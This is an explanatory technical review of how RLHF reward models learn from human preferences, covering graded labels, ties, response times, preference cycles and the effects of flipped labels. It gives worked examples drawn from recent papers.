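A soft label stops widening the gap between the two responses' scores once the model's predicted probability matches the label, which for 75% means a gap of 1.1. The other two losses keep widening the gap however large it gets, though less and less strongly. All three methods use numbers that developers choose by hand.

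*Beyond Binary Preferences* uses ordinal regression to learn where one grade ends and the next begins. Its thresholds work like the fixed cut-offs in the distributional reward model from *Diverging Preferences*, but the model learns them together with the rewards. Training also penalizes large thresholds, because the model could otherwise keep lowering the loss by scaling up every reward and threshold by the same factor.

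The researchers compared six methods using three language models, two training datasets and two benchmarks. Ordinal regression with symmetric thresholds had the best average score in 7 of the 12 combinations. It beat the margin loss by 84.3% to 80.2% in one case but trailed soft labels by a similar amount in another, so no method was consistently best.

The method reduced the size of errors more than their number. In one test, it cut the number of wrongly ranked benchmark pairs from 433 with ordinary training to 282, and the average reward gap on those pairs from 3.83 to 0.50. Some of the reduction in the gap may come from smaller rewards overall, which would shrink the errors without changing any rankings. Shifting every training label by one grade barely affected the benchmark score, which suggests that consistent grading matters more than where annotators set the boundaries between grades.

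### Ties

Ordinary Bradley–Terry training doesn't account for ties, so developers often discard them. This can waste a lot of data. Visitors to Chatbot Arena declared ties in 31% of the comparisons that Xing examined. Developers can instead count a tie as half a vote for each response, which makes the loss lowest when the two rewards are equal.

*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong et al., 2025) uses ties to train a reward model for AI-generated videos. Annotators marked individual videos as pass or fail on qualities such as physical plausibility. The researchers then paired passing videos with failing ones to form preferences, and paired passing videos with each other to form ties. The ties discourage the reward model from giving a few passing videos extremely high rewards, which a policy could exploit. The researchers didn't treat two failing videos as tied, because one can be much worse than the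 other.

One reason for using pass or fail labels was that annotators found close comparisons between two videos ambiguous. Five annotators agreed on 77.3% of the pass or fail labels and 54.7% of the comparisons. Much of that difference is due to chance agreement, which was about 55% for the labels and 30% for the comparisons, based on the reported figures. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were closer, at 0.49 and 0.35.

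A tie has the same ambiguity as an even split. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, the middle of the scale can mean that the responses are about equal or that the annotator is unsure. If annotators call a pair a tie because they missed a false claim, training on the tie teaches the reward model not to penalize that claim. Separate options for "equally good" and "can't tell" would let a developer train on the pairs marked equal and send the uncertain ones to someone with more time or expertise.

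### Comparing one preference with another

People use rating scales differently, so *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal et al., 2025) proposes asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B and C to D, and says the first preference is stronger. The model's current reward gap between C and D becomes the margin for A and B. Training treats that margin as fixed at each step, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by giving D a higher reward than C.

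The researchers first tested this with DPO on UltraFeedback, using the dataset's AI-generated scores to decide which preferences were stronger. A separate reward model judged the policies' responses against those of an ordinary DPO policy:

| Training method | Accuracy on test pairs | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | n/a |
| Score differences as margins | 71.9% | 61.3% |
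| Preferences compared at random | 71.1% | 62.4% |
| Every preference used equally often as the stronger one | 80.0% | 57.8% |

Only the stronger preference in each comparison affects the gradient. With random comparisons, the model therefore learns mostly from strong preferences, while the last method gives weak ones equal weight. The last method made the model more accurate on close pairs but less accurate on clear ones, and it produced a worse policy than random comparisons did. When the researchers randomized which preference counted as stronger, the last method's accuracy rose slightly. Its advantage on test pairs may therefore have come from how often it used weak preferences rather than from information about their strength.

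In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1 compared the strength of preferences from a set of 5,000. Training on its answers gave a win rate of 62.2%, against 56.9% for margins based on the scores. No people took part, so it isn't clear that annotators could answer such questions reliably. They would have to read four responses, often to two unrelated prompts, and decide, for example, whether they prefer one poem to another more strongly than one recipe to another.

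### Response time

Response time could reveal the strength of a preference without an extra question, since people usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the drift-diffusion model from psychology to measure preference strength from response time. In this model, evidence starts at zero and fluctuates randomly, but on average drifts towards the better response at a rate equal to the reward gap. The annotator chooses A when the evidence reaches +a and B when it reaches −a. A more cautious annotator has a higher a.

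For a reward gap r, the model gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ar))

average decision time = a · tanh(ar) / r

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. When the gap is zero, the average time is a². The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with the gap multiplied by 2a. With a boundary of 1, the two formulas give:

| Reward gap | Chance of choosing the better response | Average decision time |
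|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

Choices are almost the same at a reward gap of 2 as at a gap of 3, but the average time to choose is almost a third shorter at 3. If choosing A counts as +1 and choosing B as −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals the reward gap. For a gap of 1, both averages are 0.76.

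Most pairs have only one label and one response time, so a model trained across many pairs has to estimate these averages. Sawarni and colleagues first make rough estimates of the rewards and average times, then use a loss designed so that small errors in those estimates have little effect on the final rewards. They prove that, when rewards are weighted sums of known features, the error of a choice-only method grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while their method's error grows much more slowly.

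Their method also did better in experiments, including one with AI-generated images, but the researchers simulated all the choices and response times with the drift-diffusion model. The experiments therefore show that the method works when the drift-diffusion model is correct, but they don't show whether that model describes how people compare chatbot responses.

Xing examined response times from an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds when the difference was greatest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits). The response time carried more, but at 0.035 bits it would be useful only across many comparisons. Some participants were six times as sensitive to the same difference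 as others.

Xing suggests that response times could help separate near-ties from large differences that annotators failed to resolve. The drift-diffusion model supports this for annotators who rush. Annotators would choose A 55% of the time if the gap were 0.1 and they waited for the usual amount of evidence before deciding, or if the gap were 1 and they waited for a tenth as much. The second decision would take about a hundredth of the time. But an annotator who reads carefully and still misses a false claim has no evidence to accumulate, so the response time would look the same as for a true tie.

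Reading time is another problem. The model describes only the time spent deciding, and Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks the remaining time may depend on the text. The participants who read responses in Broukhim and colleagues' study spent 79 seconds on each pair, which could easily hide a difference of a second or so in decision time.

### ResponseRank

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid assuming an exact formula for response time. They assume only that, within a suitable group of comparisons, faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences:

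1. They group comparisons made under similar conditions, for example by the same annotator, so that a slow reader isn't compared with a fast one.
2. They rank the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest, and place an artificial item with a strength of zero at the bottom.
3. They train the reward model to reproduce this ranking with its reward gaps. The chosen response must score higher for its comparison to rank above the artificial item, and faster choices need larger gaps.

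In ResponseRank, a group with only one comparison gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so developers can mix pairs with and without timing data. The method also works with any other measure of preference strength. With simulated response times, it matched the accuracy of ordinary training using 61% to 83% of the data.

On real data from MultiPref, response time performed poorly. Ranking pairs by agreement among the four annotators worked much better. It raised the score on RewardBench 2, a reward-model benchmark, by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training, and it matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the annotators' stated strength of preference raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

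Measuring agreement requires several labels per pair, so a developer who now collects one would have to pay for more. Kaufmann and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with the resulting reward models. They did train policies for three simulated robots and a driving task, using simulated measures of strength. The policies generally improved, but the differences were often within the margin of error.

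The poor result for response time may partly reflect how MultiPref recorded it. The recorded time also included rating the strength of the preference, comparing the responses on specific qualities and explaining the choices. A fairer test would record how long the annotator took to first choose a response, before any other questions, and adjust for the length of the text.

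## Preferences that run in circles

A reward model gives each response a single score, so if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. But people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Preferences that contain a cycle like this are called intransitive. No set of scores can match all three choices, even if every label is correct.

### Where cycles come from

One person can produce a cycle by weighing different features in different pairs. Suppose an annotator picks the more accurate of two answers, or the shorter one if their accuracy is nearly equal. Answer A rates 9 out of 10 for accuracy and has 300 words, B rates 8 and has 200, and C rates 7 and has 100. If a one-point difference is too small to matter, the annotator picks B over A and C over B for brevity, but A over C for accuracy. The psychologist Amos Tversky produced cycles of this kind in experiments in 1969.

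A group can also have a cycle when none of its members does. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use the classic example, which is named after the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

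Among three voters, voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. A single AI judge's pooled answers can also form a cycle. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), this can happen because the model answers from different orderings on different occasions, each of them consistent.

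In Xing's model, low attention shrinks the difference annotators perceive between two responses but can't reverse it. Uneven attention alone therefore never makes a majority prefer the worse response; it only makes some majorities too small relative to others. A majority cycle requires something more, such as a default tendency that favours different responses in different pairs.

### The loop-sum test

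Majorities of the wrong size are still a problem for the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal r(A) − r(B). Adding the log-odds for A over B, B over C, and C over A gives

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

Xing proves that the reverse also holds. If the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, some set of rewards reproduces all the choice rates exactly.

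Preferences can fail this test without containing a cycle. Suppose annotators choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. Each preference has log-odds of 0.41, so the Bradley–Terry model requires log-odds of 0.81 for A over C, or 69%. If annotators choose A over C only 60% of the time, the loop sum is 0.41 and no set of rewards fits all three rates exactly, even though the ranking A, B, C agrees with every majority.

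Liu and colleagues use a looser standard that requires only that the majority's choice get the higher reward. They prove that if there are no ties, such rewards exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Checking every set of three responses is enough to rule out cycles, because any longer cycle implies a cycle of three.

Data can pass the loop-sum test and still be biased. If annotators favour a familiar format by a fixed amount, the effect is the same as adding a constant to the reward of every response in that format. The log-odds around a loop still sum to zero, and the reward model learns the bias.

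### How the fit can reverse a ranking

When the loop sum isn't zero, Bradley–Terry training still produces rewards, but they can contradict a majority preference, as in the previous section's example of uneven attention. Xing works through this reversal with log-odds of e for A over B, e for A over C, and 5e for B over C, where e is a small positive number. The loop sum is e + 5e − e = 5e. Setting e to 0.4 gives the choice rates in the uneven-attention example.

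For small e, training gives nearly the same result as least squares, which minimizes the squared differences between the reward gaps and the log-odds. With equal numbers of each comparison and C's reward set to zero, the best fit satisfies

2r(A) − r(B) = 2e

2r(B) − r(A) = 4e

The solution is r(A) = 2.67e and r(B) = 3.33e, so B ranks above A although most annotators prefer A to B.

The reversal happens because least squares spreads the loop sum equally over the three comparisons, subtracting 1.67e from each. B's lead over C is large enough to remain positive, but A's lead over B is only e, so it falls below zero. Least squares adjusts a pair less when the data contain more comparisons of that pair. If A and B were compared more than twice as often as either of the other pairs, A would rank first again.

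In the three-voter example, all three log-odds are 0.69, and the adjustment removes them completely. The fit gives A, B and C the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, although the true rate is 67%. This loses 0.08 bits per comparison, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

### Loops in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for the same kind of misfit in 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena. After dropping ties and pairings with fewer than 100 remaining votes, he kept the largest connected group, which had 32 AI models, 74 pairings and 15,001 votes. He found that 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it.

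Random voting noise also produces loops that don't sum to zero. To measure this effect, he fitted a Bradley–Terry model and used it to simulate the votes 2,000 times. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% across the simulations, and only 0.8% of the simulations were as cyclic as the real votes (p = 0.008).

The excess is real but small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, about one twenty-fourth of the loss in the three-voter example. Correcting for noise reduces the loss to about 0.0013 bits. The result also depends on how ties are handled, and counting each tie as half a vote for each model raises the p-value to 0.06.

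Xing suggests that uneven attention could explain the pattern, since the estimated excess was largest for coding prompts, where quality is hard to judge. But the coding result isn't statistically significant, and he found no excess for mathematical prompts, which are often hard to judge too.

A simpler explanation is that each pairing pools votes from many visitors on many prompts, since the items compared here are AI models, not single responses. Suppose three models are equally good on half of all prompts and have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 on the other half. The Bradley–Terry model holds exactly for each prompt. In the pooled votes, though, the log-odds are 0.47 for the first model over the second, 0.47 for the second over the third, and 0.80 for the first over the third. Bradley–Terry requires the last figure to be the sum of the other two, 0.94. A reward model scores responses to one prompt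 at a time, so it avoids this problem with prompts, but it still pools annotators.

### Counting cycles directly

Counting one person's cycles requires that person to compare all three pairs in a set of three responses. Most preference datasets don't allow this because each response appears in only one comparison. InstructGPT's annotators did judge several responses to each prompt, but they ranked them, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. So there are few direct counts of cycles among people who label chatbot responses.

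*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes counting cycles to check an annotator's consistency, which is cheaper than having them judge the same pairs again. The check assumes that annotators apply the same criteria throughout. The annotator who weighed accuracy against brevity would fail it even though they weren't careless.

Cycles also arise by chance. Someone who tosses a coin for each of three pairs produces a cycle 25% of the time. An annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, does so 13% of the time, because some choices go against the rewards. These chance cycles run in both directions equally often, so a surplus in one direction would be evidence against the Bradley–Terry model.

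To tell whether cycles come from individuals or from the group, researchers could compare sets of three pairs judged by one person with sets where each pair goes to a separately, randomly chosen person. In the three-voter example, the first method produces no cycles. The second produces cycles in a third of the sets on average, with eight in one direction for every one in the other.

AI judges are easier to test because researchers can ask them to compare every pair of answers. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on chatbots' answers to AlpacaEval prompts, and *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested them on long answers to questions. Two other studies used summaries: *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) and *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026).

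| Study | AI judge | Sets of three with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Gupta and Kumar, for coherence | Four judges | 0.8–4.1% |
| Zarei and colleagues | Four judges | 0–1.7% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than coin tosses. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when the three chatbots were close in quality, as you would expect if the cycles arose by chance. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the prompts, they found no cycles among the 20 chatbots. All the judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well produce fewer cycles.

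Gupta and Kumar emphasize that between a third and two thirds of articles had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. But each article had eight summaries, which form 56 sets of three, so even a low rate of cycles can affect many articles. The judge with the lowest rate had cycles in 0.8% of these sets. Scattered at random, they would affect about 36% of articles, close to the 33% found. Cycles were more concentrated for Mistral Small, the judge with the highest rate, which produced 17 out of a possible 20 on its worst article. Removing all cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible didn't consistently bring the rankings closer to human ones.

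The low rates in Zarei and colleagues' study come partly from a strict filter. The researchers had each judge compare every pair of summaries in both orders, and counted only the sets where the judge preferred the same summary both times on all three pairs. Between 117 and 365 of 800 sets qualified, depending on the judge and prompt layout. Reversing the order changed the judges' preference on 24% to 53% of pairs, so position is a much larger problem than cycles for these judges.

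Having few cycles doesn't make a judge reliable, so cycle counts can't replace test–retest agreement. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge that chose a new random ranking for each run and answered every comparison according to it would never produce a cycle, but its answers would change between runs. When they had three AI models prioritize homeless households and emergency patients, Llama had the fewest cycles but Qwen gave the most stable rankings.

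### The theorem that cycles are nearly certain

Liu and colleagues prove that, with at least three annotators, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They conclude that reward models can't fully represent human preferences. The proof covers two models of how annotators rank responses, and neither supports such a broad conclusion.

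In the first model, every ranking is equally likely, so no response is better than any other. With three annotators, any set of three responses has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a majority cycle. If 300 responses are divided into 100 separate sets, the chance that none of the sets forms a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or 0.3%. At least one cycle almost certainly exists, even though about 94% of sets don't form one.

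In the second model, responses can differ in quality. Each annotator builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing the next response, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. The weights must stay within fixed limits, so as the number of responses grows, more and more of them are almost equally good. The number of annotators does not grow.

In this model, the chance that an annotator prefers A to B is w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)), where w is the weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with each reward equal to the logarithm of the weight, so a reward model can represent the population's preferences exactly. The cycles appear only because the majority vote of a small, fixed panel is a noisy sample of that population. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, the cycles would disappear as the panel grew. The result is a reason to be careful with majority votes from a few annotators,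 but it doesn't show that reward models are inadequate.

Liu and colleagues estimate by simulation that, with just three responses, about 6% of all possible mixtures of rankings produce a majority cycle. The estimate treats every mixture as equally likely, whereas real annotators agree more often than chance. A cycle also needn't affect the best response. In another of their examples, three responses form a cycle but a majority prefers a fourth response to each of them, so a reward model could still rank the fourth first.

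### Models that can represent a cycle

General preference models predict the choice between two responses without first giving each a single score. The simplest kind takes both responses as input and outputs the probability that annotators prefer the first. It can represent any cycle, but comparing 16 responses with each other takes 120 runs of the model instead of 16, and the prediction may change with the order of the two responses.

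Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by reading each response once and representing it as a list of numbers. In the smallest version, A has two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and B has b₁ and b₂. The log-odds of choosing A over B are

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

multiplied by a factor that depends on the prompt. Each pair of numbers can be drawn as an arrow of length 1, and the formula then gives the sine of the angle from A's arrow to B's. A beats any response whose arrow is less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. Three arrows at 0°, 120° and 240° form a cycle, in which each response beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time. Without the fixed length, the arrows (r(A), 1) and (r(B), 1) give r(A) − r(B), the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

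*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this design cannot represent a response that beats all three members of a cycle. The three arrows would have to lie within the same half turn, and arrows that form a cycle never do. Longer lists of numbers help, but for any fixed length, some cycles still cannot be represented alongside a response that beats every member.

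The hybrid model adds an ordinary reward gap to the formula, so the log-odds are r(A) − r(B) plus a cyclic part. This lets the model rank one response above an entire cycle. The two parts separate cleanly only if the lists of numbers average to zero across responses. In a trained model, the averages were 0.13 and −0.51, so the cyclic part probably also captured some overall quality.

### Nash learning from human feedback

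A policy trained on a general preference model has no single reward to maximize. Google DeepMind researchers introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which turns training into a game between two policies, each trained to produce responses that the preference model favours over the other's. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing its responses.

In the three-voter example, a policy that always answered A would lose two thirds of its comparisons with a policy that always answered C. The equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time, and every answer wins half of its comparisons against it.

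Liu and colleagues present this variety as a way to preserve minority preferences. They prove that, in a game without ties or a drift penalty, the policy varies its answers only when no response beats every other by a majority. If 51% of annotators prefer one response to each alternative, the policy always gives that response. Nash learning therefore helps with cycles but not with ordinary disagreements where one side is slightly larger.

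Koriyama and Liang (2026) prove in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that Nash learning and standard RLHF produce the same policy when rewards can fully explain the preferences. When rewards leave only a small part unexplained, the policies differ only slightly, and the first two rounds of training account for most of that difference. They note that Nash learning is more pessimistic because it prepares the policy for the worst possible opponent. For preferences as nearly consistent as the Chatbot Arena votes, these results suggest that Nash learning has a small benefit over standard RLHF.

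### Do the gains justify the cost?

General preference models outperform reward models on cycles that researchers construct. Zhang and colleagues built test sets from UltraFeedback's ratings, using a different quality to decide each pair, such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness in one cycle. Their model predicted 100% of the choices, while Bradley–Terry reward models predicted 50% to 63%. This shows that a general preference model can learn a cycle, but not that annotators produce cycles.

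The evidence on ordinary preferences is weaker. On RewardBench, a reward-model benchmark, Zhang and colleagues' model scored 82.3% with 2 billion parameters, against 74.9% for a Bradley–Terry model of the same size. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. Each RewardBench item has one chosen and one rejected response, so there are no cycles to represent. The gains must come from something else, perhaps the extra numbers for each response or the limit on their size.

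Huang and colleagues found almost no such advantage on RewardBench 2, where the model usually has to pick the one good response out of four. With the 8-billion-parameter model, Bradley–Terry scored 70.10%, the general preference model 70.08%, and the hybrid 70.95%. With the smaller model, the hybrid beat the better of the other two by 1.2 points. But removing individual parts of the hybrid changed its score by similar amounts, and one reduced version scored 71.25%, higher than either full version. Differences this small could easily come from design details unrelated to cycles.

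Results for policies are mixed too. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with both kinds of preference model and compared them on AlpacaEval 2. Policies trained with the general preference model had a higher win rate in all 12 comparisons, but a lower one in ten of them after the scores were corrected for length. They wrote longer responses, with the average length rising by 65% in one case, so much of the apparent improvement came from length.

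Huang and colleagues report larger gains. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, their policy won 46.8% of comparisons, against 40.9% for one trained with a Bradley–Terry model. However, they also changed the training method. The new method gave the cyclic part a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, and it gave the ordinary reward extra weight. Their best policy therefore learned mostly from the ordinary reward, which can't represent cycles.

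These models process each response once, so they add little computation, and a developer could reasonably try one. But cycles are a poor reason to switch, because none of these studies measured cycles among human annotators and then showed that representing them improved a policy.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) instead treats cycles as a data-quality problem. Its pipeline corrects or reduces the weight of labels in cycles that contradict a gold reward model. This can remove mistakes, but it would also remove a real cycle like that of the three voters, because a reward model that gives each response one score can't represent a cycle.

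## What wrong labels do to the learned reward

Even when annotators' preferences fit a single scale, some labels won't match those preferences, because annotators sometimes click the wrong button, miss an error or guess. The simplest model of label noise assumes that annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and that some of the labels are then reversed at random. The share reversed is called the flip rate, e.

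### How flips shrink a reward gap

Suppose annotators prefer A to B with probability p. The label favours A if they chose A and no flip occurred, or if they chose B and a flip did occur:

recorded P(A over B) = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Suppose that 90% of labels would favor one response if there were no errors (p = 90%), and that 20% of labels are flipped (e = 20%). Then 74% of the recorded labels favor that response. The reward model learns the log-odds of this share as the reward gap, so the gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

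As long as the flip rate is below 50%, the recorded share for A is above half whenever p is, so flips don't change which response wins a pair. They do shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. With a flip rate of 20%:

| True reward gap | Better response wins, no flips | Better response wins, 20% flips | Learned gap | Share of gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 | 59% |
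| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 | 57% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 | 49% |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 | 33% |

The learned reward gap between two responses can't exceed 1.39, because at most 80% of labels can favour the better response. A true gap of 4 is four times as large as a true gap of 1, but the learned gap is only 2.3 times as large. The reward model therefore understates how much worse a dangerous error is than a clumsy sentence.

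Because the shrinkage is uneven, the noisy labels no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. For three responses with true rewards of 4, 2 and 0, the learned gaps between neighbours are 0.99 each and add up to 1.97. But the labels give a gap of only 1.32 between the first and the last, so they fail the loop-sum test.

The misfit can reverse a ranking when some pairs are missing. Suppose A, B, C and D have true rewards of 4, 3, 1.5 and 0, and annotators compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the learned reward for A is 1.32 above D's. B is 0.80 above C, which is 0.80 above D, so B is 1.60 above D and ranks ahead of A. More labels on the same three pairs wouldn't help, but comparing A with B would restore the order.

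### How many flips reward models tolerate

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping labels in HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and Chatbot Arena votes. The researchers trained four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters as reward models, and concluded that performance hardly changed until they had flipped 30–40% of the labels. With 30% flipped, 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 88% of their original accuracy.

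Those percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A model that started at 70% accuracy and kept 90% of it would fall to 63%, losing about a third of its advantage over guessing. Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF kept the least, 78.9%, which would reduce an accuracy of 70% to 55%.

Wu ran a similar experiment on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, with two reward models. One was DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and the other was Gemma-2, with 2 billion. He measured both accuracy and the average reward gap on test pairs. The average gap halved at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma-2. DeBERTa's accuracy fell much more slowly:

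| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs whose winner changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

With 50% of the labels flipped, the labels contain no information and DeBERTa could only guess, so its whole advantage over guessing was 17.4 points. Flipping 30% of the labels removed about a quarter of that advantage.

Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more noise, but a comparison of two models can't establish this, especially as they also differed in architecture and learning rate. The flip formula predicts that small gaps halve at a flip rate of 25%, and a gap of 2.2 at 19%. One of the two results falls below this range and the other above it. Each model made only one pass through the data, which may not produce the best fit. Wu also estimated the halving points from a curve fitted to only five flip rates.

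Wu estimates that 10–15% of the labels in HH-RLHF were already wrong before he flipped any, because Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of pairs. If both groups were equally error-prone, the earlier conversion from agreement to error gives about 25%. Flipping another 16.3% of labels would then bring the total to 33%, rather than the sum of 41%, because some flips correct labels that were already wrong.

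*Beyond Binary Preferences* shifted graded labels from HelpSteer2, which run from −3 to 3, up or down by one grade at random, and the benchmark scores barely changed. A one-grade shift can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it can't turn it into a preference for the other response. Because the shifts were random, they also tended to cancel out. The result therefore shows that the method tolerates small random errors, but it doesn't show whether the method tolerates a bias that all annotators share.

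The other test replaced labels with random grades. A random grade favours the wrong response as often as the right one, so replacing half of the labels removes about as much information as flipping a quarter of them. The table shows scores on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, another reward-model benchmark:

| Labels replaced | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
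| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Small differences in these scores mean little. In the shift test, RewardBench scores ranged from 80.8% to 84.6%, and the highest came from the model trained entirely on shifted labels. But the overall pattern matches the other two studies. Performance falls gradually at moderate noise and collapses only when the labels are close to random.

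### Why accuracy hides the damage

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which response in each pair it scores higher. If every pair had unlimited labels, randomly flipping fewer than half of them would shrink the gap between the two scores without changing which is higher, so accuracy wouldn't fall. In practice, accuracy falls because the dataset is finite, which makes the smaller gaps hard to distinguish from zero.

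Wrong labels in the test set hide part of the fall. If a share t of the test labels is wrong at random, then

measured accuracy = t + (1 − 2t) × true accuracy

If t is 25%, measured accuracy falls by only one point for every two points of true accuracy lost, so DeBERTa's measured 4.5-point fall would be a true fall of 9 points.

Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in the accuracy figure. With 10% of training labels flipped, the response DeBERTa scored higher changed on 11.3% of test pairs, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. So about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, judged by the test labels. Wu doesn't report how often two models trained on unflipped labels disagree, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between training runs.

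Calibration can be even more misleading, because it may improve as the labels get worse. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* measured expected calibration error, the average gap between the probabilities a model predicts and how often those predictions come true. For a model trained on UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels reduced this error from 0.183 to 0.086.

The likely reason is that the original model was overconfident. Suppose it predicts a 95% chance for responses that turn out to be better only 80% of the time. Flipping 20% of the training labels would lower the prediction to about 77%, which is closer to 80% even though the labels are worse. A model that predicts 50% for every pair has no calibration error under the paper's measure, which counts each pair in both orders. Low calibration error is therefore reassuring only if the model also separates good responses from bad ones.

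Comparing a reward model with one trained on clean labels is more sensitive. In Wu's experiment, a standard statistical test on the two models' answers detected the errors in 64% of comparisons when 10% of the labels were flipped, and in all of them when 20% were flipped. But developers rarely have a clean version of their data. The average reward gap is easier to monitor, but it also changes with the model, the training settings and the difficulty of the pairs, so a small gap doesn't by itself mean the labels are wrong.

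### Flipping close pairs and clear pairs

Real mistakes aren't spread evenly, and annotators probably make more of them on close pairs. Wu compared the effects of flipping labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps and on the 30% with the largest. Flipping the smallest-gap pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models and changed DeBERTa's preferred response on 40% of test pairs. Flipping the largest-gap pairs left the signal mostly intact and changed DeBERTa's preference on 23%.

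If this result holds up, ordinary annotation errors are much more harmful than experiments with random flips suggest. But the theory predicts the opposite result. Flipping the labels on a pair that divides annotators evenly still gives an even split, while flipping them on a pair where 95% prefer one response teaches the model a strong preference for the other.

It also conflicts with an earlier study of the same dataset. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their reward gaps for each training pair. A negative average means that the models favoured the rejected response. They then sorted the pairs by this average, divided them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth:

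- The two lowest tenths, where the average was negative, produced models that were worse than guessing. Flipping their labels improved the results.
- The next two tenths, with averages near zero, produced models that did about as well as guessing.
- The other six tenths all taught the models something useful, although the highest tenth wasn't the best.

Wu doesn't specify whether his "lowest-margin" pairs had the gaps nearest zero or the most negative gaps. Flipping the labels on the first kind should do little, because the model learns almost nothing from them, while flipping the labels on the second kind should help. Wu's results look more like what we would expect if the two groups had been swapped, so someone should replicate them before developers rely on them.

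Chittepu and colleagues also concentrated simulated errors on close cases, and their method was robust to those errors. However, they flipped labels indicating which of two preferences is stronger, so their test isn't a direct replication either.

### What reward models learn from very noisy labels

Reward models trained on noisier labels rely more on length. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a response's reward and its length rose from 0.16 with no added flips to 0.22 with 10% and 0.29 with 30%.

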